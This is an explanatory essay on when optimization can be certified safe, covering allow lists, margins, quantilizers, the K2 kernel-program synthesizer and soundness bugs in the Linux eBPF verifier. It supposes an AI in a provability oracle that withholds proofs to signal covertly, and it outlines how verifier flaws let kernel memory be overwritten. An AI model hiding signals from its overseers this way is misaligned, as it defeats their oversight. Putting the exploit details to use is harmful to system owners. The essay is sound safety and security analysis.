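# Certifying an optimizer safe: process, metric, domain and legibility

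## The argument from process, metric and domain

An optimizer searches a set of candidates for one that scores well on a metric. Examples include a route planner that compares roads by travel time and the training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network makes fewer errors. People use optimizers when they find it easier to grade an answer than to work one out. But they don't know the answer until the search returns it, and it may do harm that the metric doesn't measure. Certifying an optimizer as safe means giving good grounds, before the search runs, for believing that its answer will do no such harm.

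One argument about when such grounds exist comes from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. In *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?*, a short pseudonymous post published on the forum LessWrong on 30 December, StrivingForLegibility (2023) claims that people can be justifiably confident about the safety of a search when they sufficiently understand its process, metric and domain. The post is informal, and "sufficiently" needs to be specified in much more detail before anyone can apply the claim.

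### A search over five heating plans

Suppose a heating controller must choose one of five plans for warming a cold room. Each plan has a score from 0 to 100 (invented for this example) for how close it will bring the room to 21 °C within half an hour.

| Plan | Score | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump at half power | 70 | yes |
| Fire on the living-room floor | 80 | no |
| Heat pump at full power | 90 | yes |
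| Gas oven on, door open | 60 | no |
| Open the blinds | 40 | yes |

Each plan is a *candidate*, one possible output of the search. The five plans together are the *domain*, the set of candidates the search may return. The *metric* is the function that gives each candidate a score. An *unsafe candidate* is one whose intended use would break a stated safety condition, here that no plan may burn or poison anybody in the house. The metric measures only warmth, so the last column has no effect on the scores. The *process* is the procedure that picks which candidates to score and which one to return.

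The simplest process is argmax, which scores everything and returns a candidate with the highest score:

```
def argmax(domain, metric):
    best = None
    best_score = -infinity
    for candidate in domain:
        score = metric(candidate)
        if score > best_score:
            best = candidate
            best_score = score
    return best
```

The program starts with no chosen plan and a best score of minus infinity, so any ordinary score will beat it. Half power scores 70 and becomes the chosen plan. The floor fire scores 80 and replaces it, and then full power scores 90 and replaces the fire. The oven and the blinds both score below 90, so the program returns the heat pump at full power. If the controller had run out of time after two plans, it would have returned the fire. The fire would also have won a tie at 90, because it comes earlier in the list and the program only replaces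 a plan with one that scores strictly higher.

Scoring every candidate is hopeless when the domain is large. Gradient descent, the usual process for neural networks, instead nudges a candidate's numbers again and again in whatever direction improves the score, and it generally ends up somewhere near the top without any promise of reaching it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the shortfall *optimization error*: the gap between what the algorithm returns and the best candidate it could have returned given its training data. Engineers often accept some of it on purpose, for instance by stopping the training early. (In machine-learning papers the domain usually goes by the name "hypothesis class" and the metric by "objective function". Many of those papers minimize a loss where argmax maximizes a score, which makes no difference to the argument.)

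Researchers do not agree on what an optimizer is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a system that runs a search internally and contains an explicit representation of its objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching. *Optimization*, a page from Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, describes optimization much more loosely, as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. That seems to include even a ball rolling into a valley. The search definition is more convenient for certification because it picks out three parts that a person can inspect, namely the process, the metric and the domain. However, the argument doesn't cover a system that steers the world without an identifiable search.

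### Specification, formal proof and Goodhart's law

A *specification* is a precise statement of the property a system must have. For argmax, it might be that the program returns a member of the domain whose score no other member exceeds. A *formal proof* derives a specification from listed assumptions by steps that a machine can check. The proof for argmax rests on the fact that after each pass through the loop, `best` holds the top scorer among the candidates so far. This is true after the first pass and every later pass keeps it true, so it is still true when the list runs out.

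That proof assumes a finite list with at least one entry, and a metric that gives every candidate a finite number. If the list is empty, the program returns `None`, which isn't a heating plan. *safety data sheets for optimization processes*, a later post in StrivingForLegibility's series, says formal verification is valuable because it puts such assumptions at the top of the proof as axioms, where people can inspect them.

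Even a provably correct argmax will return the floor fire whenever the fire scores highest, because its specification concerns scores and doesn't include the safety condition.

Goodhart's law is the general name for this problem with metrics. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Optimizing harder means raising a threshold m and keeping only the candidates with M above it. As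 m rises, the average G of the remaining candidates may keep climbing, level off below its maximum, or sink to its minimum, depending on how G and ξ are distributed.

Safety is a narrower matter than G. Opening the blinds on a winter night serves the goal badly and breaks no safety condition.

### The premises, and three illustrations

With these terms in place, StrivingForLegibility's argument comes to four premises and a conclusion.

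1. Solving an optimization problem involves a process, a metric and a domain.
2. In some cases people can safely choose a metric and leave the choice of candidate to the process. In other cases this leads to bad results, in the pattern of Goodhart's law.
3. People who sufficiently understand the process, the metric and the domain can reach a justified verdict on whether the search is safe.
4. In some cases a theorem that the domain contains no unsafe candidate is sufficient understanding.

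The conclusion is that a key difference between safe and unsafe uses of optimization is *legibility*, the degree to which people can understand a system well enough to justify claims about what it will do.

Under premise 3, people can reach a verdict, but that verdict may be "unsafe". Argmax over the five heating plans, with the fire's score raised to 95, is about as legible as a search can get, and it returns the fire every time. So legibility separates the searches people can judge from those they can't, and it separates safe from unsafe only if people then decline to run the searches they have judged dangerous. StrivingForLegibility presumably has this in mind, but the conclusion needs it as an extra step. Also, if "sufficiently" just means "enough to justify the verdict", premise 3 is true by definition and rules nothing out.

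StrivingForLegibility supports the premises with three illustrations. One is paying for results. When a country with a cobra problem offers money for dead cobras, some people hunt wild cobras and others start breeding them. The post takes its theory from the economist Robin Hanson, who explains in *radical pay for results* that such payments work better when the payer can measure the desired outcome quickly and accurately, and when the payer is more averse to risk than the agents. They are less useful when the payer can watch the agents and knows what they should be doing. Hanson gives selling a house as a good case for an auction among agents, because the seller cares about the price, anybody can observe it, and the seller knows little about finding buyers. StrivingForLegibility concludes that people who know what a delegate should do, and can supervise it, should simply give instructions,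 and would like software to follow the same plan.

The analogy is looser than it looks. Argmax has no attitude to risk, so half of Hanson's theory does not apply to it, and Hanson is arguing for more payment by results. The demand on the metric does carry over. In *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results*, a study of aid contracts, Clist and Verschoor (2014) point out that a good measure must do more than correlate with the desired outcome. The number of dead cobras, for example, may have tracked the decline of wild cobras well enough until someone offered a bounty for them.

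Fitting a line to data is an example of safe optimization. Statisticians run an optimizer to find the line closest to their data points, and they are right not to worry that it will scheme to escape the computer. StrivingForLegibility contrasts this with recurrent neural networks, which can implement arbitrary programs. The post adds that even a public market in candidate lines would probably be fine, since one honest participant who submits the best line is enough. However, the honest participant is needed only to get a good answer. If every participant were dishonest, the market would return a bad line, but the search would still be safe as long as a bad line hurts nobody.

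The last illustration comes from "Subsystem Alignment", an essay by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want a program that only ever outputs 1, where a single 0 is a catastrophic failure. The problem is easy for people who can read the code but very hard for people who can only watch it run. StrivingForLegibility takes a program whose answer is nearly obvious and remarks that a formal proof can still settle it, which is useful because intuitions about obvious things have been wrong before. The proof takes one line for a loop whose only instruction is to print 1. Nothing in the program can print a 0, so no run of any length contains one.

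This proof concerns a single program, however, while premise 4 concerns a whole domain. A checker between the search and the user can connect the two. *Optimization Markets*, the previous post in the series, describes software that holds a bounty and releases it only when somebody submits a solution that the software can verify. The user then receives only solutions that pass the check, however unconstrained the search was.

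### Condition 1: nothing unsafe in the domain

If every candidate in the domain is safe and the process returns only candidates from the domain, it follows directly that whatever the process returns is safe.

The five heating plans fail this condition, because two of them are unsafe. Strike out the fire and the oven, and the remaining three satisfy it. The metric now makes no difference to safety. Reverse all the scores, so that argmax hunts for the *worst* way to warm the room, and it opens the blinds. The house stays cold and the plan burns or poisons nobody. (If a cold night could kill someone in the house, the safety condition should have mentioned cold, and the blinds would have belonged among the unsafe plans. A proof can't repair an omission of that kind.)

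This makes premise 4 precise and adds a requirement missing from the premise, that the process stay inside the domain. The later post on *safety data sheets for optimization processes* includes that requirement. It recommends limiting the domain before the search begins, so that a thermostat's search, for example, never includes lighting a small fire, rather than evaluating the fire and rejecting it. It also recommends an allow list of known-safe candidates over an ignore list of known-unsafe ones. In the heating case, an allow list excludes dangerous plans that nobody thought to put on an ignore list, though it also excludes some harmless ones.

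### Condition 2: a margin larger than the error

Often nobody can clear the domain, and then the metric has to keep the unsafe candidates from winning. Write s(x) for the score of candidate x. Let e be the process's error, in the sense that the process always returns some candidate from the domain that scores no more than e below the top score. Let a be the best safe candidate. The condition is that, for every unsafe candidate u,

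s(a) > s(u) + e.

The top score is at least s(a), so the returned candidate r has s(r) ≥ s(a) − e. By the condition, s(a) − e is greater than the score of every unsafe candidate. So r outscores every unsafe candidate and cannot be one of them.

In the heating table, the best safe plan, full power, scores 90 and the best unsafe plan, the fire, scores 80, so the margin is 10. A process with an error of 5 must return a plan that scores at least 85, and only full power does. The controller that ran out of time after two plans returned the fire, so its error was 10. The condition fails in that case because the margin is not more than the error.

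If the process ranks candidates by estimates that may each be off by h in either direction, it can overrate a poor candidate by h and underrate the best one by h, so the true score of its choice may be as much as 2h below the best. With h = 5, these errors can eliminate the whole margin. Full power and the fire can then both receive an estimate of 85, in which case argmax returns the fire because it comes first in the list.

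Premise 2 is that in some cases people can safely pick a metric and leave the rest to the process. The margin condition describes one class of such cases exactly. It also explains what went wrong with the cobras. Once breeding brings in more dead cobras per day than hunting does, the unwanted candidate scores higher, and no improvement in the process will help. Establishing the margin requires knowing the highest score of any unsafe candidate. This is trivial with five rows, but in a large domain it may be as hard as the original search.

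### Condition 3: a small enough chance of an unsafe result

Many processes involve chance, and for those the natural guarantee is a probability. If each run returns an unsafe candidate with probability at most d, then the probability that n runs return at least one unsafe candidate is at most n × d. This follows from the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The runs don't need to be independent.

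Suppose a controller runs argmax correctly 99% of the time and, because of a fault, picks one of the five plans at random the other 1%. Argmax returns full power, so only the fault can produce an unsafe plan. Two of the five plans are unsafe, so d = 0.01 × 2/5 = 0.004, or a 0.4% risk per evening. Over 25 runs the risk is at most 10%, and about 9.5% if the faults are independent. Over 250 runs, which take a winter or two, the bound reaches 100% and no longer excludes anything, while the exact risk for independent faults is about 63%.

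The faulty controller fails the margin condition because a fault may open the blinds, which scores 50 points below the top score. It still meets the risk condition if a risk of 0.004 per run is acceptable.

A guarantee about the size of the error can also be probabilistic. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) bounds the probability that an optimizer fails to reach a given tolerance after a given number of steps, and uses the union bound to combine several such guarantees. The same kind of bound applies to the heating plans, which have a margin of 10. If a process misses the top score by 10 or more in at most one run in a thousand, it returns an unsafe plan in at most one run in a thousand, so d = 0.001.

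Here, 99.6% puts a number on the phrase "justifiably confident" in Premise 3. Being 99.6% confident in one run differs from being confident in 250 runs, but StrivingForLegibility's wording of the premise doesn't distinguish them.

### What happens when one score changes

The conditions give different results when only the fire's score changes. In the table below, Condition 1 applies to the domain with the fire and the oven removed. Condition 2 applies to all five plans, with an error of 5. Condition 3 also applies to all five, with the faulty controller and a tolerated risk of 0.004 per run.

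| Score of the floor fire | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | holds | holds (margin 10) | holds (risk 0.004) |
| 88 | holds | fails (margin 2) | holds (risk 0.004) |
| 95 | holds | fails (fire scores highest) | fails (risk 0.994) |

If the fire scores 88, it is still second best, so an exact argmax still returns full power and the faulty controller is no more dangerous than before. A process with an error of 5 may now return either plan, though it may also keep returning full power for years. Each condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a failure removes the guarantee without showing that anything bad will happen. If the fire scores 95, it is the best plan according to the metric. The working 99% of the faulty controller now returns it on every run, and only the fault ever picks anything else.

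That jump from 0.004 to 0.994 comes from a process that always picks the highest-scoring candidate. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. She worried about a maximizer whose metric leaves out something its operators care about, such as a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over candidates that people already trust, keeps only the top-scoring fraction, and draws at random from that fraction.

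Suppose experienced heating engineers choose the fire 0.05% of the time, the oven 0.05%, and the three safe plans equally often otherwise. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of that distribution returns full power every time when the fire scores 80 or 88. When the fire scores 95, it fills 0.05 of the 10 percentage points kept, so the quantilizer returns it in 0.5% of runs, compared with 99.2% for the faulty controller (the oven accounts for the rest of the 0.994 in the table). No change of scores can push the total risk above 1%, because the two unsafe plans make up only 0.1% of the engineers' choices and keeping a tenth multiplies that by at most ten. *when to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that quantilizing gets the highest expected score possible if no action may become more than t times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The 1% is still a risk per run,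 so 25 runs could carry a risk of up to 25%, and someone has to know how rarely the engineers choose the unsafe plans.

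## Domains that can be proved to contain nothing unsafe

With the fire and the oven removed, anyone can check the remaining three heating plans by reading the list. For domains too long to read, a *domain proof* is a formal proof that no candidate in the domain is unsafe. Some enormous domains have short proofs, because the difficulty depends less on the domain's size than on how regular it is and which safety condition must be proved.

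### A line through three points

Take the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). A candidate is a line y = mx + c, specified by the pair of numbers m and c. The metric is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points, and the process minimizes it. The best line has slope 1.5 and intercept 1/3. It passes 1/6 below the first point, 1/3 above the second and 1/6 below the third, so its total squared error is 1/36 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 1/6.

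No other line does as well. Change the slope by p and the intercept by q, and the total becomes

1/6 + (p + q)² + (2p + q)² + (3p + q)².

The terms that mix p and q with the old errors cancel, because the signed errors add up to zero and so do the errors multiplied by their x values. Squares are never negative, so the total cannot fall below 1/6. It stays at 1/6 only if p + q and 2p + q are both zero, which forces p and q to be zero. (The argument needs at least two different x values. If all three points had x = 1, every line through their average height at x = 1 would tie.)

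This determines which candidate wins, but the search would be just as safe without it. The safety comes from the much weaker fact that every candidate is a pair of numbers. A pair of numbers contains no instructions and cannot open a file or send a message. It does nothing until somebody multiplies by one number and adds the other. That is true of the worst line as well as the best, so the search stays safe even if the data is corrupted, the metric is wrong or the process stops too early.

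The proof also covers very little about how a line is used. A line used to set a patient's dose from body weight can give a fatal dose. Proving that use safe would require a safety condition on doses and a domain restricted to lines that meet it.

### Enumeration and rich domains

A more demanding safety condition is that a tic-tac-toe program never loses. Here, each candidate is a strategy, meaning a complete rule for which square to take in every situation. A computer can easily test one strategy by playing it against every possible sequence of replies. If the program moves first, there are at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 such sequences over a whole game.

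Testing every strategy this way is hopeless. There are 9 opening moves, then 7 possible answers to each of 8 replies, and so on, which multiplies out to about 10^133 strategies (an overcount, since some games end early). However, the board has only nine squares, each of them blank, X or O, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 positions. Start from the finished games and work backwards:

- A finished position is good if the program has not lost.
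- A position with the opponent to move is good if every reply leads to a good position.
- A position with the program to move is good if at least one of its moves leads to a good position.

The empty board is good. If we restrict the domain to strategies that always move to a good position, none of them can lose, because every reply from a good position leads to another good one. Fewer than 20,000 simple checks are enough to prove that this domain contains nothing unsafe, even though it has too many strategies to list.

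Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee the strategies it will find. Greater intelligence usually makes an agent uncontainable, but it may not in a narrow domain that people can search exhaustively. The entry uses the same example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player only draws against a person who knows the basic strategies, provided that neither player acts outside the game.

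A *rich domain* is too large and irregular for people to search, and its known rules do not let them easily exclude particular outcomes. Chess meets the first half of the definition. As Arbital points out, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. But the rules of chess still exclude many outcomes. A bishop moves diagonally, so it never leaves the colour of square it started on. Chess is therefore rich with respect to the claim "this program never loses", but not with respect to "this bishop stays on white", which people can prove without knowing which move the program will choose.

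### Allowed and forbidden lists

When a domain is too rich for a proof, its designer can restrict it with a list. If it is an allow list, the designer can finish the domain proof by checking each entry. A forbidden list, or ignore list, requires showing that everything *off* the list is safe, and nobody can search all of that in a rich domain.

The thermostat in *safety data sheets for optimization processes*, which never considers lighting a fire, could follow either an allow list or a forbidden list. Suppose the allow list lets it run the heat pump at one of ten power levels for a whole number of minutes from 1 to 60. This rule generates 600 plans but takes only a few seconds to check. The forbidden list permits anything except an open fire or the gas oven. Then the household buys a paraffin heater and connects it to the controller. With the allow list, the controller can't use the heater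 until someone has looked at it and added it to the list, whereas with the forbidden list, the controller may light it that same evening.

The same post uses a test from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Software passes if it would do no harm even if it suddenly became omniscient and omnipotent. A search that only excludes candidates on a forbidden list fails if the list omits even one dangerous candidate that scores well, because a better search will find it. A search confined to an allow list of safe entries passes, because a better search only finds the best of them sooner. The post still recommends that people check the outputs by hand, in case the criteria for "safe" were wrong.

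### K2, a random search over kernel programs

The kernel is the core of an operating system, where a faulty program can crash the machine or read anybody's data. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, for example to filter network traffic. These programs use an instruction set called BPF (eBPF in newer papers). Before running one, the kernel passes it to a built-in checker, usually called the verifier. The verifier tries to prove that the program terminates, does not crash, stays within its permitted memory and leaks no kernel data. If the proof fails, the kernel rejects the program.

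*Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2021) presents K2, a compiler that takes a BPF program and searches for a shorter or faster one that does the same thing. Ordinary compilers improve programs by fixed rules, which often produce code that the checker rejects. For example, merging two one-byte writes into one two-byte write is normally harmless, but the checker rejects the merged write if its address on the program's stack is misaligned.

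K2 starts from the output of the standard compiler, Clang, and changes it at random. It may replace an instruction, change one of its operands, blank it out, alter the width of a memory access, or replace two neighbouring instructions at once. It gives each new candidate a cost,

cost = α × error + β × performance + γ × safety.

The error term measures how far the candidate's outputs are from the original's and is zero only for an equivalent program. The performance term counts extra instructions or estimates extra running time. The safety term is zero for a safe program and very large for an unsafe one. K2 generally keeps a candidate with a lower cost than the current program, and sometimes keeps one with a higher cost, which lets the search escape dead ends. If K2 is equally likely to propose a change and its reverse, the probability of keeping a higher-cost candidate is e^(−kΔ), where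 Δ is the increase in cost and k is a constant. This probability is 37% for kΔ = 1 and under 1% for kΔ = 5.

K2 starts with the quicker check, running each candidate on a set of test inputs. If the candidate passes them all, K2 uses Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to check whether any input would make the candidate and the original give different outputs. If Z3 finds such an input, K2 adds it to the tests so that later candidates with a similar fault fail quickly. If Z3 proves that none exists, the two programs are equivalent. K2 checks memory safety in much the same way, by checking whether any input would push a given access out of bounds.

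K2 builds some safety properties into every candidate, so they need no check. For example, it only generates forward jumps, so no candidate can loop and every candidate terminates.

K2 differs from the safety data sheets only in that it does not discard unsafe candidates during the search, because the route from the current program to a better safe one may pass through an unsafe one. This is harmless because K2 examines unsafe programs without loading them into the kernel and never returns them. They are outside the domain, which contains only the programs the search may return.

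This is practical only because Xu and colleagues made the equivalence checks about a million times faster on average, partly by checking a small window of instructions at a time. For one program from the networking project Cilium, a check that had not finished after 24 hours took under 7 milliseconds with these changes.

They tried K2 on 19 programs from the Linux kernel, Facebook, Cilium and academic work. K2 shortened every one of them, by between 6% and 26% compared with Clang's best version. The search took anything from seconds to days:

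| Program | Instructions (Clang) | Instructions (K2) | Search steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xdp_redirect_err | 18 | 16 | 889 | 10 seconds |
| xdp_fwd | 155 | 128 | 2,851,203 | 1.7 hours |
| xdp-balancer | 1,771 | 1,607 | 10,251,406 | 46.5 hours |

The average delay per packet fell by 1.36% to 55.03%, depending on the program and the load, but the number of packets handled per second rose by at most 4.75%, and in one case not at all.

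At the end, K2 loads its best programs into a real kernel and discards any that the kernel's checker rejects. The checker accepted all 38 that Xu and colleagues loaded. It would still protect the kernel if K2 were badly wrong about memory safety, but it never compares a program with the original. Equivalence rests entirely on K2's logical model of BPF instructions, which Xu and colleagues tested against real executions but did not prove correct. A mistake in that model could yield a program that the kernel correctly accepts as safe but that drops the wrong packets.

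### Defects in the kernel's checker

The kernel therefore depends on a *sound checker*, one that never accepts a program that violates the specification, though it may reject some that satisfy it. The Linux checker works largely by tracking ranges. If a register (a storage slot in the processor) holds something between 0 and 7, then after adding 8 it holds something between 8 and 15. A memory access that is in bounds for the whole range is in bounds whichever of those values the register holds. A range can be wider than necessary, though this may make the checker reject a safe program, but it must include every value the register can take or the proof fails.

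Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found a case of the second kind. When a program stored −1 (64 ones in binary) in a 64-bit slot, a wrong type conversion in the checker's source code made the checker record the upper 32 bits as zeros. If the program then shifted the number right by 32 places and kept only the last bit, the checker computed 0 but the machine computed 1. An attacker could use that bit to compute a length, so that the checker allowed for 8 bytes but the machine wrote 16. The extra 8 bytes would overwrite a stored memory address with one the attacker chose.

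Mistakes like this are hard to notice because a wrong acceptance is typically silent, as the Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (2025) points out. Sun and Su expose these mistakes by running an accepted program and recording a value that actually occurs in a register. They then add code that does something forbidden exactly when the register holds that value. A correct checker has to reject the new program, so if the checker accepts it, its range for the register has missed a real value. In one month this method found 15 previously unknown bugs. Two of them let an attacker take full control of the machine, and one of those two was four years old.

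Another hole came from a list of what was forbidden. Some kernel functions return either a memory address or, if they fail, zero, and a program must test for zero before doing arithmetic on the result. The checker applied this rule only to the result types on a list. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) report in *eBPF Security in the Wild* that Linux 5.8 introduced a new type and nobody added it to the list. A program could copy the result, add 1 to the copy and then test the original. If the original was zero, the checker treated the copy as zero too, though it was 1, and attackers could use that mismatch to access arbitrary kernel memory. A list of types on which arithmetic is *allowed* would have excluded the new one by default.

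Chen and colleagues count 2,766 vulnerabilities in BPF, mostly from bug fixes in the kernel's source history. Of these, 520 are in the checker and 1,851 are in the runtime, the code that accepted programs call while they run, where even a perfect checker would not have helped.

A bug in the kernel's checker is less likely to let through an unsafe program from K2 than one from an attacker, because K2's candidates must also pass its own separately written checks. An attacker can write a program specifically to get past the kernel's checker.

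One remedy is to prove the checker itself sound. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, built a tool called Agni that translates the checker's source code into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether a computed range can ever miss a real value. Across 16 kernel versions, Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs, all of which unrelated changes had since fixed, and it proved the range tracking in the newest version sound. The range tracking came to about 2,100 lines, while Sun and Su put the whole checker at around 20,000. Some of the 15 bugs they found were in the range analysis that others had already verified. Sun and Su explain that the specifications behind such proofs may be incomplete or may differ from the actual code.

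Keeping the proof up to date was also hard. Agni needed 2.5 hours for Linux 4.14, 36 hours for 5.19 and several weeks for 6.4, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Agni*, and it did not finish for 6.5. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, attribute this to the growing complexity of a clean-up step that all the range operations share. Six operations were wrong on their own and gave correct results only because the clean-up step tidied their inputs. After the kernel's developers accepted corrections to the six, Agni could prove the operations and the clean-up step separately, and it finished on version 6.8. Agni now runs as part of the kernel's automated tests (Rutgers University, *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni*).

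By 2026 the proofs extended to a release candidate of Linux 7.1. However, *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) shows that they relied on an unstated assumption that at least one real value fits everything the checker has recorded about a register. That assumption fails on a branch that no run can take. If a register must hold 15 and the branch requires at most 10, an older version of the checker produced a range with minimum 15 and maximum 10. It then reset the range to allow any value and kept analysing the dead code, where it could find errors that would never occur. Faults of this type persisted for more than three years. They let no unsafe program through, but after a reboot the checker rejected valid networking programs and a whole cluster of servers lost its connections. The fix detects impossible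 states and drops the branch. Its central routine has its own formal proof and is now in the kernel.

Other parts of the checker also have proofs. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) reports that Linux 6.18 replaced an earlier multiplication routine with one that has a machine-checked proof. Nobody has proved the whole checker sound. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), a basic reason is that the checker has no formal specification and its code had more than doubled in four years.

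A sound checker would still enforce only what its specification covers. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bugs in programs that the checker accepts. One program ignored the length of the file names it copied, so it leaked about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory with each name. K2 would preserve a leak like that, because it returns only programs equivalent to the original.

### The cost in usefulness

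Sound checkers reject some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. A program writes a first block of length u at the start of the buffer, then a second block of at most 800 − u bytes right after it. The second block can never run past byte 800. But the checker keeps separate ranges for the second block's starting point and length, each from 0 to 800. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

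Yudkowsky's Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle is about as restricted as an AI system can be. An AI of any intelligence searches for proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, using Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. The proofs go to a checker, and the people outside see only one bit per theorem: 1 if the checker accepted a proof and 0 if not. If the checker is sound, a 1 means the theorem is provable, but a 0 means very little, because the AI may have failed to find a proof or withheld one.

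The AI's only remaining choice is whether to withhold a proof, but it can encode information in those choices over many questions. With 20 provable theorems, it can choose which ones to prove and so produce any of 2^20, or about a million, patterns of bits. The drawback of this restriction is that people learn only whether statements they had already thought of are provable. In many fields the hard part is finding the right statement, and the AI cannot suggest one.

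This leads to an objection to the whole approach. People want powerful searches largely because they hope for answers they could not have thought of themselves, and a system that can help in unforeseen ways can presumably also harm in unforeseen ways. Arbital gives the example of cooling a house in the 11th century. People then would have understood running river water over its surfaces, but they lacked the physics to recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, so their allow list would have left it out. If they had allowed sketches they could not follow, they could not have told an air conditioner from a device that fills the house with poison gas.

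The objection is too strong as it stands, and K2 is a counterexample. In a load-balancing program from Facebook, K2 found a replacement that is wrong in general but right in that one place, because a register always holds a particular value there. Xu and colleagues doubt that a compiler with fixed rules could easily find such replacements. Nobody had to foresee this one, and the bounds checks covered it like any other candidate. So an optimizer can help in ways nobody foresaw and still be guaranteed not to cause a harm that people have specified. The objection still holds for harms that nobody has specified, and the 11th-century householders could not have specified most of what might go wrong with an unknown machine.

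The usual reply is that restrictions need not be permanent. *safety data sheets for optimization processes* suggests starting with extremely aggressive constraints, then carefully loosening them to let candidates back in. BPF's constraints have been loosened many times. Kernels before version 5.2 rejected any program of more than 4,096 instructions. Later kernels dropped that limit for privileged users and instead cap the number of instructions the checker examines at one million. A longer program still has to pass every safety check, so this was a clean way to loosen the constraints. Helper functions, the kernel routines that BPF programs may call, are more of a problem. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that developers have been adding helpers to get around the checker's limits on what a program can express, and that these helpers also bypass the checker's guarantees.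 The hole in the forbidden list also came from a new feature, the result type added in Linux 5.8.

A safer way to loosen the check is to ask for more evidence. The eBPF Certificate Framework lets a user whose program fails the ordinary check supply a proof that the disputed step is safe, and the kernel only has to check that proof. The framework and a similar project have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject. But the new proof checker was about 5,000 lines of unverified code. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, including proof steps that it accepted without checking, and showed that a forged proof could get an arbitrary unsafe program into the kernel.

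The replacement checker, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, and it runs 1.3 times faster than the original. It still depends on the C compiler, on a model of the kernel's behavior, and on the old checker to state correctly what needs proving. Its design suits gradual loosening because a table, separate from the rest of the code, holds the algebraic rules that a proof may use. To allow a new rule, a developer proves that rule correct and adds it to the table, without changing the checker's proof.

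## Domains that can express any program

If developers kept loosening the constraints on BPF, the domain would eventually include every program a computer can run. StrivingForLegibility concludes that a domain proof is impossible for recurrent neural networks because they can already implement arbitrary programs. The conclusion holds for most safety conditions, but for a simpler reason, and it rules out less than it seems to.

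### How a recurrent network can run any program

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At each step it multiplies the old state and the new item by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a function f to every number. In the construction below, f leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises anything lower to 0, and lowers anything higher to 1.

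In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that such a network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified version of the proof. It splits the tape at the machine's current position and treats the two halves as stacks, where only the top symbol is accessible. Moving along the tape then means taking a symbol off one stack and putting it on the other.

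A single neuron can hold a whole stack as the digits of a decimal fraction. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, and the top of the stack comes first. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is therefore 0.31.

| Operation on the stack x | Arithmetic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Put a 0 on top | x/10 + 1/10 | 0.31 becomes 0.131 |
| Put a 1 on top | x/10 + 3/10 | 0.31 becomes 0.331 |
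| Take a 0 off | 10x − 1 | 0.131 becomes 0.31 |
| Take a 1 off | 10x − 3 | 0.331 becomes 0.31 |
| Read the top symbol | f(10x − 2) | 0.131 gives 0, 0.331 gives 1 |

All of this uses only multiplication, addition and f, the operations a network performs in one step. Other neurons record which rule the machine is following. The network can't compute only the row of the table it needs, so it computes every row in parallel and copies the right result back. This takes several network steps for each step of the machine.

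The construction needs unlimited precision, because every symbol on the stack adds a digit. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, so the neuron would start to lose the bottom of the stack at around the 17th symbol. A more compact encoding would fit more symbols, but not an unlimited number. The construction also needs unlimited time, because the network must keep running until the machine halts, but networks in practice take a fixed number of steps per item.

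Nowak and colleagues do not suggest that trained networks work this way. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, thinks gradient descent is unlikely to find such weights, because a slight change to any of them would scramble the stack. If every neuron can output only 0 or 1, the network is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory however long its input. Trained simple recurrent networks seem to behave much like finite-state machines. In the experiments Merrill reviews, they could not reliably recognize strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which requires counting without limit.

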